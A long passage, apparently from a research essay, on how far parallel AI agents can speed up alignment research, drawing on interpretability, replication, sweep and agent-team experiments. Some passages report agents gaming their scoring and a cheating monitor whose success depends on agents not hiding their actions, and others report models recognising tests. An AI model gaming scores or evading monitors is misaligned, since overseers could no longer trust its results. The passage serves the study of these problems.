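One of the newer methods describes a whole activation in ordinary text instead of labeling its parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write the description and another to reconstruct the activation from it. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases of test awareness that did not appear in the model's output. Petri's measurements of test awareness rely on model output, so they would miss these cases.

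Other researchers have gone back to neurons. Nick Cammarata, who started the 2023 project at OpenAI, recalls that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in one modern model have one main job, and argues that the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. They also replaced a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

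These results are much better than those of 2023, but they are still not a full explanation. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a hundred, and its description is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. Among 10,000 passages, the description correctly picks out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires but wrongly picks out 495 others, which is the "don't stop" problem again. A description of when a neuron fires can also leave out what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that makes a model more likely to write "John", both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. The neuron's automated description doesn't mention the name. In a companion piece, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually beat a keyword search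 but did less well than a classifier trained on labeled examples. And as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, nobody outside the large companies knows whether the Goodfire methods work on those companies' unpublished models.

Over three years, researchers moved from studying neurons to features, and some of them moved back. The slow step was working out which parts are worth labeling, rather than labeling them. A thousand times as many labels in 2024 would mostly have described features that some researchers now think were the wrong thing to study. Extra workers could still have helped by running the dull controls that few people wanted to run, such as trying each method on a random network.

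### Replications

A replication repeats a published experiment to see whether the result holds. Each replication usually covers one paper, and people replicating different papers don't have to wait for each other. The work on a single paper is mostly serial, because the replicator has to work out what the original researchers did, rebuild the code, and train the models before running the tests and comparing the numbers.

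The replication benchmark that Jones cites splits each paper into an average of about 416 graded pieces. The best AI system in his 2025 account could do only about a fifth of them, but agents have since become much better at long programming tasks. The pieces are divided for grading, and a team of agents could not do them all at once because some depend on others. If an agent trains the wrong model in the first hour, every piece that depends on that model will fail.

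Bloom provides a small example of replicating an alignment result. Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four Claude models when judging options that included its own work. Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom four example transcripts in the style of that test, and its agents generated 150 new conversations for each model. These produced the same ranking, though the percentages differed because the two tests measured the bias differently. The researchers then gave one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, more time to think. Its bias fell because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, not because it chose more evenly.

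This case was easy because it needed only conversations with existing models. Interpretability results often take more preparation. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how people at five organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, replicated and extended work that traces how a language model gets from a question to an answer. Goodfire first had to train replacement components for GPT-2 Small, a much older model, on 100 million tokens of text. The organizations could work in parallel, but each had to finish such preparations before it could trace anything.

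A failed replication is hard to interpret, because either the paper or the agent may be wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 papers are correct, and an agent replicates 80% of the correct papers and none of the incorrect ones. It will fail on 36 papers, 16 of which are correct. How much a second attempt helps depends on how different the second agent is from the first. If its mistakes are independent, about 23 failures remain, and about three of those are the agents' fault. If it is a copy that fails on the same unclear instructions, all 36 remain, and a person has to go through them.

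Differences between agents can also show how much a finding depends on the analyst's choices. Méloux and colleagues cite a study in which research groups analyzed the same brain scans to answer the same question and got different results. With AI agents, anybody could run this kind of test on an alignment dataset in an afternoon. Copies of one model would probably make similar choices, though, so close agreement among them would mean less than agreement among separate research groups.

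Repeating an experiment also doesn't catch every kind of error. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image-recognition network in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across several dog neurons. Interpretability researchers took this as evidence that networks store unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now says it was the only such circuit they saw, that nothing in the network uses the combined signal, and that nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind. A faithful replication would have found the same circuit and might have reinforced the mistake. A search for a second example, or for anything that used the signal, could have exposed it years earlier. Thousands of agents could do such a search in parallel once somebody thought to ask for it.

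### Hyperparameter sweeps

A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose before training a model, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. In a sweep, researchers train the model once for each of many settings and compare the results. Each training run is one unit of work, which requires the code, the data and a way to score the trained model, and doesn't depend on any other run.

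The simplest hyperparameter sweep is a grid search, which tries every combination of the chosen values. With five hyperparameters and four values for each, that takes 4^5, or 1,024, runs. Random search picks combinations at random. If 5% of possible combinations are good enough, 59 random runs have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 1 − 0.95^59 is about 0.95. That holds for any number of hyperparameters. If only one of the five hyperparameters matters, 59 random runs test 59 different values of it, while the grid's 1,024 runs test only four. Both methods are entirely parallel, since researchers can choose the settings for every run before the first one starts.

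Adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next run, so it needs fewer runs but has to do them in sequence. Suppose researchers want the best of 1,000 possible learning rates, performance rises to a single peak and then falls as the rate increases, and each run takes two hours. They could test all 1,000 at once. They could also test 45 evenly spaced values at once, then the 42 values around the best one. Or they could do one run at a time, narrowing the range after each result.

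| Method | Runs | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1,000 | 1 | 2 hours |
| Coarse, then fine | 87 | 2 | 4 hours |
| One at a time | 15 | 15 | 30 hours |

A laboratory with a thousand idle machines would choose the first method, and one with a single machine would choose the last. The middle method is often the best tradeoff, since one extra round cuts the computing by more than 90%. Real results are noisy and may have several peaks, so the reduction is usually smaller. More copies of an AI researcher make little difference to any of the three methods, because chips do most of the work and the copies can't train models without them.

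Some adaptive methods take no extra time. In one, researchers start 81 runs at once, each of which would take 81 hours to finish. They stop the worst two thirds after one hour, then the worst two thirds of the remaining runs after 3, 9 and 27 hours, which leaves one run to continue to the end. The sweep takes 81 hours, as it would if every run finished, but uses 297 machine-hours instead of 6,561. The method fails if the best setting starts slowly and researchers stop it after the first hour.

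Agents can also change the training method between runs, as the AARs that train models against alignment benchmarks do. The sweep then becomes an automated research loop, and extra agents can only run more loops in parallel.

Researchers can easily merge the results of a sweep by taking the best score, but the best of many scores is partly luck. If none of 1,000 settings makes a difference, about 50 will still pass a test that lets through one chance result in 20. The neuroscientists in the salmon study got their result because the standard analysis of the time didn't correct for this. The usual remedy is to retest the top few settings on new data, which adds another round.

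An alignment score may also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic says that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment. A sweep for the training method with the lowest deception score might select one that makes the model less deceptive, or one that makes it better at recognizing tests. The more settings the sweep covers, the more likely it is to include a method that improves test recognition.

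Researchers can also use a sweep to test how fragile a result is. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found their neurons readable at every size. Gupta and colleagues varied Bloom's settings in their test of self-preference and measured how well the resulting rankings of the four Claude models agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.66 when they changed the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they changed the length of the conversation, and only 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as least biased almost every time, but the order of the other three depended on the settings. The runs in a sweep like this can all happen in parallel, so a larger workforce with enough chips could do one for every alignment result that anybody relies on.

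| | Evaluations | Feature labeling | Replications | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | One conversation | One feature or neuron | One paper | One training run |
| Waits for | Scenario and scoring rules | Trained autoencoder (for features), recorded activations | Published method, code and models | Code, data and score |
| Merging | Average the scores | Store labels in a catalog | Compare with published results | Take the best or map the range |
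| Checking | Compare judges with human readers | Predict when the part fires | Repeat with a different agent | Retest leaders on new data |
| Serial part | Choosing and validating the measure | Deciding which parts to label and how they fit together | Steps within a paper, explaining failures | Adaptive rounds, choosing the score |

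## Experiments with teams of AI alignment researchers

In the work described so far, someone decides what to run and AI systems carry it out. In 2026 Anthropic ran two experiments in which small teams of AARs also chose what to try next after every score. Both teams made fast progress on measurable alignment problems. Neither experiment tested what a larger team would have added, so the best evidence on that comes from other machine-learning tasks.

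### Nine agents on one problem

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this situation with two models. A small, weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. In the worst case, the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, but ideally even flawed labels bring out abilities the strong model already has.

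Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the one the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 70%, and the best possible score is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. The teacher in the experiment had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. On the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

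Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AARs then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per AAR-hour.

The AARs had much more working time than the two people, who would have worked a combined 112 hours at eight hours a day. But the AARs did far better for roughly the same money, since the people's hours would have cost about $17,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its second experiment.

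The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high. The AARs could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so a team could pick methods that happened to suit the test set. Some also raised their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries. Both problems are reasons to test the winning methods on data not used in the search.

On such data, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking answers to math problems and 0.47 on checking code, where the best human-tuned method reached about half that, according to Anthropic. The second method scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse at code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

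The researchers also tried one of the AARs' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the AARs' most effective method, but the full report says it scored 0.78 on the original task. The method uses the untrained model's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels, and on production data those preferences were too weak to help. The researchers suspect they measured the preferences too crudely. It is unknown whether the 0.97 method would have worked.

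### Different starting directions

Each of the nine AARs started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. For comparison, Wen and colleagues started a second team of nine with no suggestions. It progressed more slowly and finished lower, at less than 0.7, a little under three times the human baseline.

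To see why, the experimenters had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, then measured how evenly each team's ideas were spread across them. They used Shannon entropy, which is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all the families, where p is the share of ideas in each family. A team whose ideas all belong to one family scores 0 bits, and a team whose ideas are spread evenly over eight families scores 3 bits. The undirected AARs soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed AARs' ideas stayed spread out, although these AARs could read each other's results on the same kind of forum.

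During development, the researchers tried giving the AARs more detailed guidance by having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and progress was much worse. Many of the ideas involved self-training, and many that sounded sensible did not work. An AAR with a vague direction could drop a bad idea after a small test, while one with an assigned idea used up computing on it. The AARs also did worse with a fixed workflow of planning, coding, testing and analysis than with none.

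The AARs did best when every finding was copied into each AAR's own workspace. A searchable database was less useful because an AAR had to know what to search for. These trials were informal, but they suggest that fairly simple coordination tools can change how much a team gets done.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes the second experiment, by Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Wen and Kirchner had also worked on the first. The experiment covered ten failures, including deception, flattering users and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Five AARs worked on each failure. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained models with two to seven billion parameters. Training took about half an hour per method on a single GPU.

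Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one share is low. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, compared with 57% using an ordinary average. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

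The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AARs had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. A separate team worked against a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads). Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others it closed only 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%, respectively.

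The monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of those 39 produced a reported method. The low rate depends on the AARs not trying hard to hide what they do, so tests on unseen data would still be needed with agents that tried hard to hide their actions.

#### The comparison with people

For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea but could not run it and then revise it. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the AARs took the lead after 6.4 hours on average.

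This is weaker evidence about the quality of ideas than it sounds. The AARs' result is the best of about 150 scored methods per failure, which biases it upward. At a steady pace, five AARs would have tried around 20 methods in the first 6.4 hours, each informed by earlier scores. Their methods were compared with about four human ideas per failure, all first drafts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. One round of revision might have been enough for some of those ideas to do both.

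The best human idea for deception had the same core as the AARs' winner. Both trained the model to keep giving the honest answer it gives to a plain question when the user applies pressure. They differed mainly in the refinements. On this failure at least, the AARs may have done better because they had the chance to keep improving an idea and the human researchers didn't. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues think the results support a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, AARs search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

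#### More search, more safety?

Each AAR tried about 30 methods, and most of the progress came early. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value within the first quarter of a run.

The later gains on the benchmark may also have improved safety less. For two failures, the researchers took methods from different points on the leaderboard and tested them with the Petri audit, which rates behavior from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the three scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. A larger team could therefore raise the benchmark score without making the model much safer. But with only four methods tested per failure, the researchers couldn't tell whether the safety gains had stopped or only slowed.

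Progress also slowed in runs on larger models. Twelve AARs worked for a week on a 72-billion-parameter model, trying to fix ten failures together. They found their best method after about three and a half days, and the next 112 submissions produced nothing better. A similar team working on a 32-billion-parameter model was still improving on the last day.

The most encouraging result for alignment in practice came from an experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, tested more than 50 sets of training data on it in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. In the first experiment, a method found on small models had failed to transfer to production. Sonnet 5 avoided that problem by searching on the production model itself, but each attempt took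 more compute. The comparison covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was working on, whereas Anthropic's own training has to address many others.

#### When the loop gets slower

These searches were fast because the failures showed up in short tests. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues worry about failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days and that take many such runs to measure reliably. In that case, they expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

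If one round of training and testing took three days, the 30 rounds that each AAR completed in two days would take 90 days, no matter how many AARs there were. That is the longest waiting period Amodei proposes.

The researchers suggest two ways around this. One is to train a model to predict which methods will work, so that AARs run only the most promising. The other is to find short tests that predict the results of long ones. If a one-hour test were good enough for 25 of the 30 rounds, the search would take about 16 days. People would first have to check the short test against long runs, each of which would take days no matter how many AARs were available.

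### Why directions helped in one experiment and not the other

Different starting directions made a large difference in the experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. In the second experiment, however, the 30 runs that started from a human-written idea performed about as well as the 30 that started without one.

They then tested the effect of variety directly, using jailbreaks. Seven teams had no human idea, seven had one idea shared by all five AARs, and seven had a different idea for each AAR. The teams with five ideas started out more varied than those with a shared idea, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5, which is equivalent to using 3.7 families of methods equally instead of 2.8. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three types were near 0.4 bits, or little more than one family. The teams with no human idea finished highest, though the difference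 was within the margin of error.

One explanation is that the variety didn't last. The experiment supports this for jailbreaks, since its AARs didn't stay spread out, unlike the directed AARs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The jailbreak result is therefore little evidence about the value of variety that lasts. The closest test of lasting variety was a pair of runs in which a judge rejected any method that wasn't novel enough, but the two runs had opposite audit results and don't settle much. On flattery, the novel methods got a better benchmark score but did worse in the Petri audit. On power-seeking, they matched the old benchmark score and did much better in the audit.

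The directions also differed in kind, since the first experiment used vague suggestions and the second used complete proposals that an AAR had to implement faithfully before changing anything. Specific ideas produced poor results while the first experiment was being developed, which fits this explanation, although Claude had written those ideas. Nobody has tried vague suggestions on the ten failures.

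A third possibility is the survey of published methods that all the AARs in the second experiment could read. It might have supplied the variety that the first team got from its starting directions, or led everyone to the most popular method. On flattery, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. On power-seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one answer over another. To find out, researchers would have to compare teams with and without starting directions, with no survey for either. They haven't done this.

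The value of variety may depend on the problem. If a well-known method works and mainly needs tuning, agents lose little by all working on it. If the best method is an unusual combination, more exploration should help, as in the heavy-tailed field described earlier. This is plausible but untested, as is the possibility that Opus 4.8 needed less guidance than the Opus 4.6 agents in the first experiment.

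Chance is also a plausible explanation for the different results. The benefit in the first experiment comes from one team of nine in each condition. The second experiment repeated its comparisons many times, so its finding of no benefit is better supported, at least for the failures and kinds of direction it tested. Running two more teams on weak-to-strong supervision would cost around $36,000, which seems worth spending to find out whether a vague sentence can raise the PGR by 0.3.

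### What sharing adds

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the number of agents. The first compared nine AARs with nine other AARs and with two people. The second used five AARs for each failure, and when it used twelve, it also changed the models, the scoring and the computing budget.

One test in the second experiment comes close, because it changed whether five AARs could learn from each other. A team with the shared forum closed 23.3% of the gap on flattery over its first 150 methods, while a team without it closed 17.1%. But each figure comes from a single run, and Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than this. Another team, which had the literature survey but no internet access, closed 29.4%. Losing the internet seems unlikely to help, so the difference between 29.4% and 23.3% is probably noise, and it is about as large as the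 apparent benefit of the forum.

### Experiments that change the number of agents

Researchers have varied team size on other machine-learning tasks. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran a system built at Meta on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. Each worker was an AI agent with its own GPU. A central program stored all the solutions so far and gave each free worker one or two of them to improve. The table shows the average percentile the system would have reached among the human competitors.

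| Workers | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, without sharing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four workers achieved as much in three hours as one did in a day, so they were eight times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 1.5 in the growth equation. Going from four workers to eight added almost nothing at 24 or 72 hours, which corresponds to a λ near zero. The standard errors are between three and four points, so neither value is precise, but a single exponent clearly fits these results badly. If the experiment had stopped at four workers, large teams would have looked far more promising.

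The last row shows how much of the gain depends on sharing. Eight workers who started each solution from scratch were well ahead of one worker after three hours, but less than two points ahead after three days. The extra workers found the easy solutions sooner, but to get much further they had to build on each other's work.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, in which N is the number of workers and t is the time in hours:

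g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

percentile = 100 × g / (g + 1)

With logarithms to base 10, this formula gives about 57, 70 and 74 for one, four and eight workers after a day, which is close to the measurements. It would give 83 for a hundred workers and 91 for a hundred thousand. These extrapolations are weak evidence, because the formula assumes that a large enough number of workers can reach the 100th percentile. It therefore excludes a ceiling like Trammell's, even though the change from four workers to eight looks rather like the effect of one.

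Each worker came with a GPU, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of more labor from the effect of more computing power. Results could be quite different in a capability hold with many AI copies and few spare chips.

#### One team of a hundred, or ten teams of ten

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 100 agents in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. Agents had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, which included machine learning, GPU programming and formal mathematics. A program scored every attempt. The agents worked alone, in teams of ten with a shared forum, or, on four of the tasks, in a single large team.

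When agents worked alone, adding more of them soon helped little. Depending on the task, the best of 50 agents made 81% to 100% of the gain that the best of 100 made. A single team's score improved at first as the team grew, but it fell on all four tasks when the team went from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

The reason is a tradeoff between cooperation and luck. If B agents form teams of k, the expected score of the best team is roughly:

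μ + σ × √(2 × ln(B/k))

Here μ is the average score of a team of that size and σ is the standard deviation between teams. Cooperation raises μ. Running more teams raises the second term, since one of them is more likely to do unusually well.

One of the machine-learning tasks was to classify the points in a network. Agents working alone scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten scored 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The square root is only an approximation for small numbers, and the exact figures for a bell curve are that the best of 100 draws is 2.51 standard deviations above the average and the best of ten is 1.54. The best of 100 agents working alone should therefore score about 82, and the best of ten teams about 92. The teams' measured advantage was slightly larger than this difference of about 10 points. A single team of 100 gets only one draw,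 so it can do better than the others only by having a high enough average.

Large teams probably lose their advantage because agents copy each other. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good result efficiently through a small team, but it can leave a hundred agents in a large team refining the same solution. Separate teams preserve variety throughout the run, whereas the five human ideas in the jailbreak experiment did not.

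The evidence on large teams is still limited, since Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each size above ten. In the teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have prevented the decline. The benefit of teams also varied among the machine-learning tasks. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents by 17% on the network task and by 9% on another, but were 2% worse on a third.

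When a manager agent assigned all the work and the others could report only to it, teams did worse than separate agents on all three tasks where the researchers reported a comparison. The other agents often had to wait for the manager, which added a serial step that the forum didn't have.

#### More agents or more time

On the network task, adding a second agent helped much more than giving one agent more time. Doubling an agent's time from six hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while using those 12 hours for two agents working together for six hours each raised it by 5.4 points. The opposite should happen if a problem needs one long chain of thought. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) similarly found that, past a certain point on four benchmarks, continuing one session improved the result no faster than starting new, independent attempts.

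Time still matters. An agent that has run out of ideas gains little from another six hours, but a better agent might use them to build on what it has found. The workers in *AIRA2*, which always had fresh solutions to improve, were still making progress after three days. Long chains of work may depend on the agents' ability as well as on the problem, so a workforce of fixed ability could make poor use of the extra time that a capability hold provides.

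#### When extra agents did little

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four agents with one. The four did better on three of four tasks, by 21% on one. They did no better at improving the training of a small language model, the task most like the Anthropic experiments. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested teams of different sizes on three tasks and found a different best size for each.

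Sometimes the equipment that agents use limits how fast they can work. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes more than a thousand agent sessions that shared a set of GPUs. Agents queued for every GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent kept its GPU reserved while preparing its program. After a restart that fixed this and several other things, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many programs per hour on the same GPUs. Adding more agents would probably have made the queue longer. In *AutoScientists*, by contrast, the training runs took only a few minutes, and the agents spent most of the time thinking and handling data. Giving the same team more GPUs made it faster, but by a smaller factor than the increase in GPUs.

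Adding agents helps most clearly when the work divides well. *Agensh* (2026) had agents reproduce existing software in six hours and checked the results with automatic tests. The average share of tests passed rose from 19% with one agent to 21% with eight and 29% with 128. On one program, the share rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128, but only to 55% with 1,024. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each additional agent came with a physical robot to experiment with, and larger groups found a good way to train the robots much faster.

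### The experiment Trammell proposes

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Fixing the period separates the effect of duplication from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. If nine agents find ten improvements in the first week and two in the second, we can't tell from the decline whether nine was too many. If teams of nine and 90 start from the same point and both stop after a week, the difference in their results comes from their size.

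Researchers could then see at what team size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Trammell would also repeat the experiment with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes. The experiments with *AIRA2* and the teams of up to 100 agents already cover part of this, but not for alignment research.

Anthropic has released the code for both of its experiments, so an alignment version would be fairly easy to set up. Teams of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 AARs could each work on weak-to-strong supervision for a day. At $22 an hour per AAR, one set of runs with all 121 AARs would cost about $64,000. Five sets would cost about $320,000 and give some idea of how much the results vary by chance. Some of the 81-agent runs should use nine separate teams of nine. Others should give all 81 AARs only as many GPUs as the team of nine had, since a developer can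 copy a model much more easily than it can obtain chips. The researchers should compare the winning methods on new datasets and on a larger model, because a team of 81 that gets a higher PGR may only have found more ways to overfit to one test set.

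## Conceptual work, choice of direction and the checking of results

In the experiments with teams of AARs, people had already chosen the problem and written a program to score the answers. Arguments that alignment will be slow mostly concern conceptual work, such as choosing what to measure and judging what a large body of results implies. People often call this work serial, and some of it is, but a thousand copies can also fail to speed it up for reasons other than one step having to wait for another.

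### Why extra copies may not help

In the ten-day deception project, one person spent five days choosing how to measure deception. Each day's thinking may have depended on the day before, in which case the choice was strictly serial and adding people wouldn't have finished it sooner. Or the person may have written down twenty reasonable measures on the first morning and spent the rest of the week unable to tell which was best. Twenty copies of the model could have worked out all twenty by the afternoon, but the team would still have been stuck because nobody could score them. A third possibility is that a good judge was available but the model's twenty measures were all bad.

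| Why more copies don't help | What would help |
|---|---|
| Each step needs the result of the one before | Faster thinking, faster experiments, tools that remove steps |
| Nobody can score the results | A better measure, more or better reviewers |
| The model does the work badly | A stronger model, better instructions, more thinking per attempt |

The reason a thousand copies failed matters during a capability hold, because developers can't use a stronger model but can still improve their measures and hire reviewers. The failure alone doesn't reveal its cause. A laboratory could find the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as giving the same copies ten times as long, letting better judges pick among their answers, or giving the problem to a stronger model. Mathematicians saw the effect of a stronger model in 2026, when problems that people had expected to take decades were solved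 within weeks.

The causes are also easy to confuse because one can look like another. A team that can't score its attempts can't make twenty and keep the best, so it works through one idea at a time. To an outsider, this looks the same as work that has to be done in sequence.

### Judging research proposals

Research taste is the ability to judge in advance which ideas and directions will be fruitful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested one part of it, telling good proposals for safety research from bad ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as why defenses that do well on benchmarks fail against new attacks in real use. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their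 disagreements and revised their scores.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal that the researchers preferred in 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Random guessing would get 50%, with a standard error of about five points, so Fable 5 was barely above chance. The other models' scores could not be distinguished from chance. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a more general shortfall, as none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work tasks met the standard it expects of employees.

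The 77% estimate for people applies only to clear cases. When the researchers scored proposals alone, they agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement with researchers from outside the pair reached 68%, but only for judgments that somebody held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised the estimate to 77%. On an ordinary pair of proposals, experienced people had no reliable shared judgment to compare a model's against.

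In 17% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, one person had misread the proposal, which a second reader can fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations, and an experiment might settle those. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which neither more readers nor more experiments would obviously resolve.

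Readers of the *TASTE* announcement complained that the comparison was unfair because only the human researchers had discussed their answers, and that the researchers had spent little time on the task, about ten minutes per proposal including reading and discussion. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked, but thought that a good enough reasoning model should gain more from its own thinking time than from simulating a discussion. Fable 5 did improve with more thinking, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. Letting several copies of a model argue before they answer would be an inexpensive next test.

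Some of the models' failure looks like a bias toward direct answers. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, far worse than guessing. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models tended to prefer whichever answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but developers could fix a flaw of this kind during a hold, without a stronger model.

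The benchmark also can't show whether the experienced researchers were right, because its labels record which proposals they liked and nobody carried the projects out. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

### Judging arguments

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that tests models on questions people can settle only by argument, not by experiment. In the largest part, models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and their ratings are compared with those of human specialists. Another part checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last part consists of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many of them about an agent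 that interacts with copies of itself.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on a scale where guessing gives 0 and noise in the human ratings limits the best attainable score to about 91. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with Cooper. But when several people rated the same argument, they agreed with one another more closely than the models agreed with them.

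This looks like a shrinking weakness of present models, and the work the index measures isn't serial. Once somebody has written the rating rules, 1,461 copies could each rate one argument. Building a position, which the index doesn't measure, may be serial, because an objection forces a change in the theory and the changed theory then faces a new objection.

Cooper and colleagues attribute models' weakness at conceptual work to training, which depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback. Models are therefore usually worse at tasks whose results nobody can verify by experiment or proof. If they are right, the lack of a clear test makes conceptual work hard to check and is also part of why models do it badly.

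### Designing experiments

Models do much better on questions that an experiment can settle. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and people eight machine-learning problems, each with a score to improve. To separate judgment from programming, it let contestants only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed AI system wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU. At least two specialists, who had worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts was the human standard.

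The main result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach it

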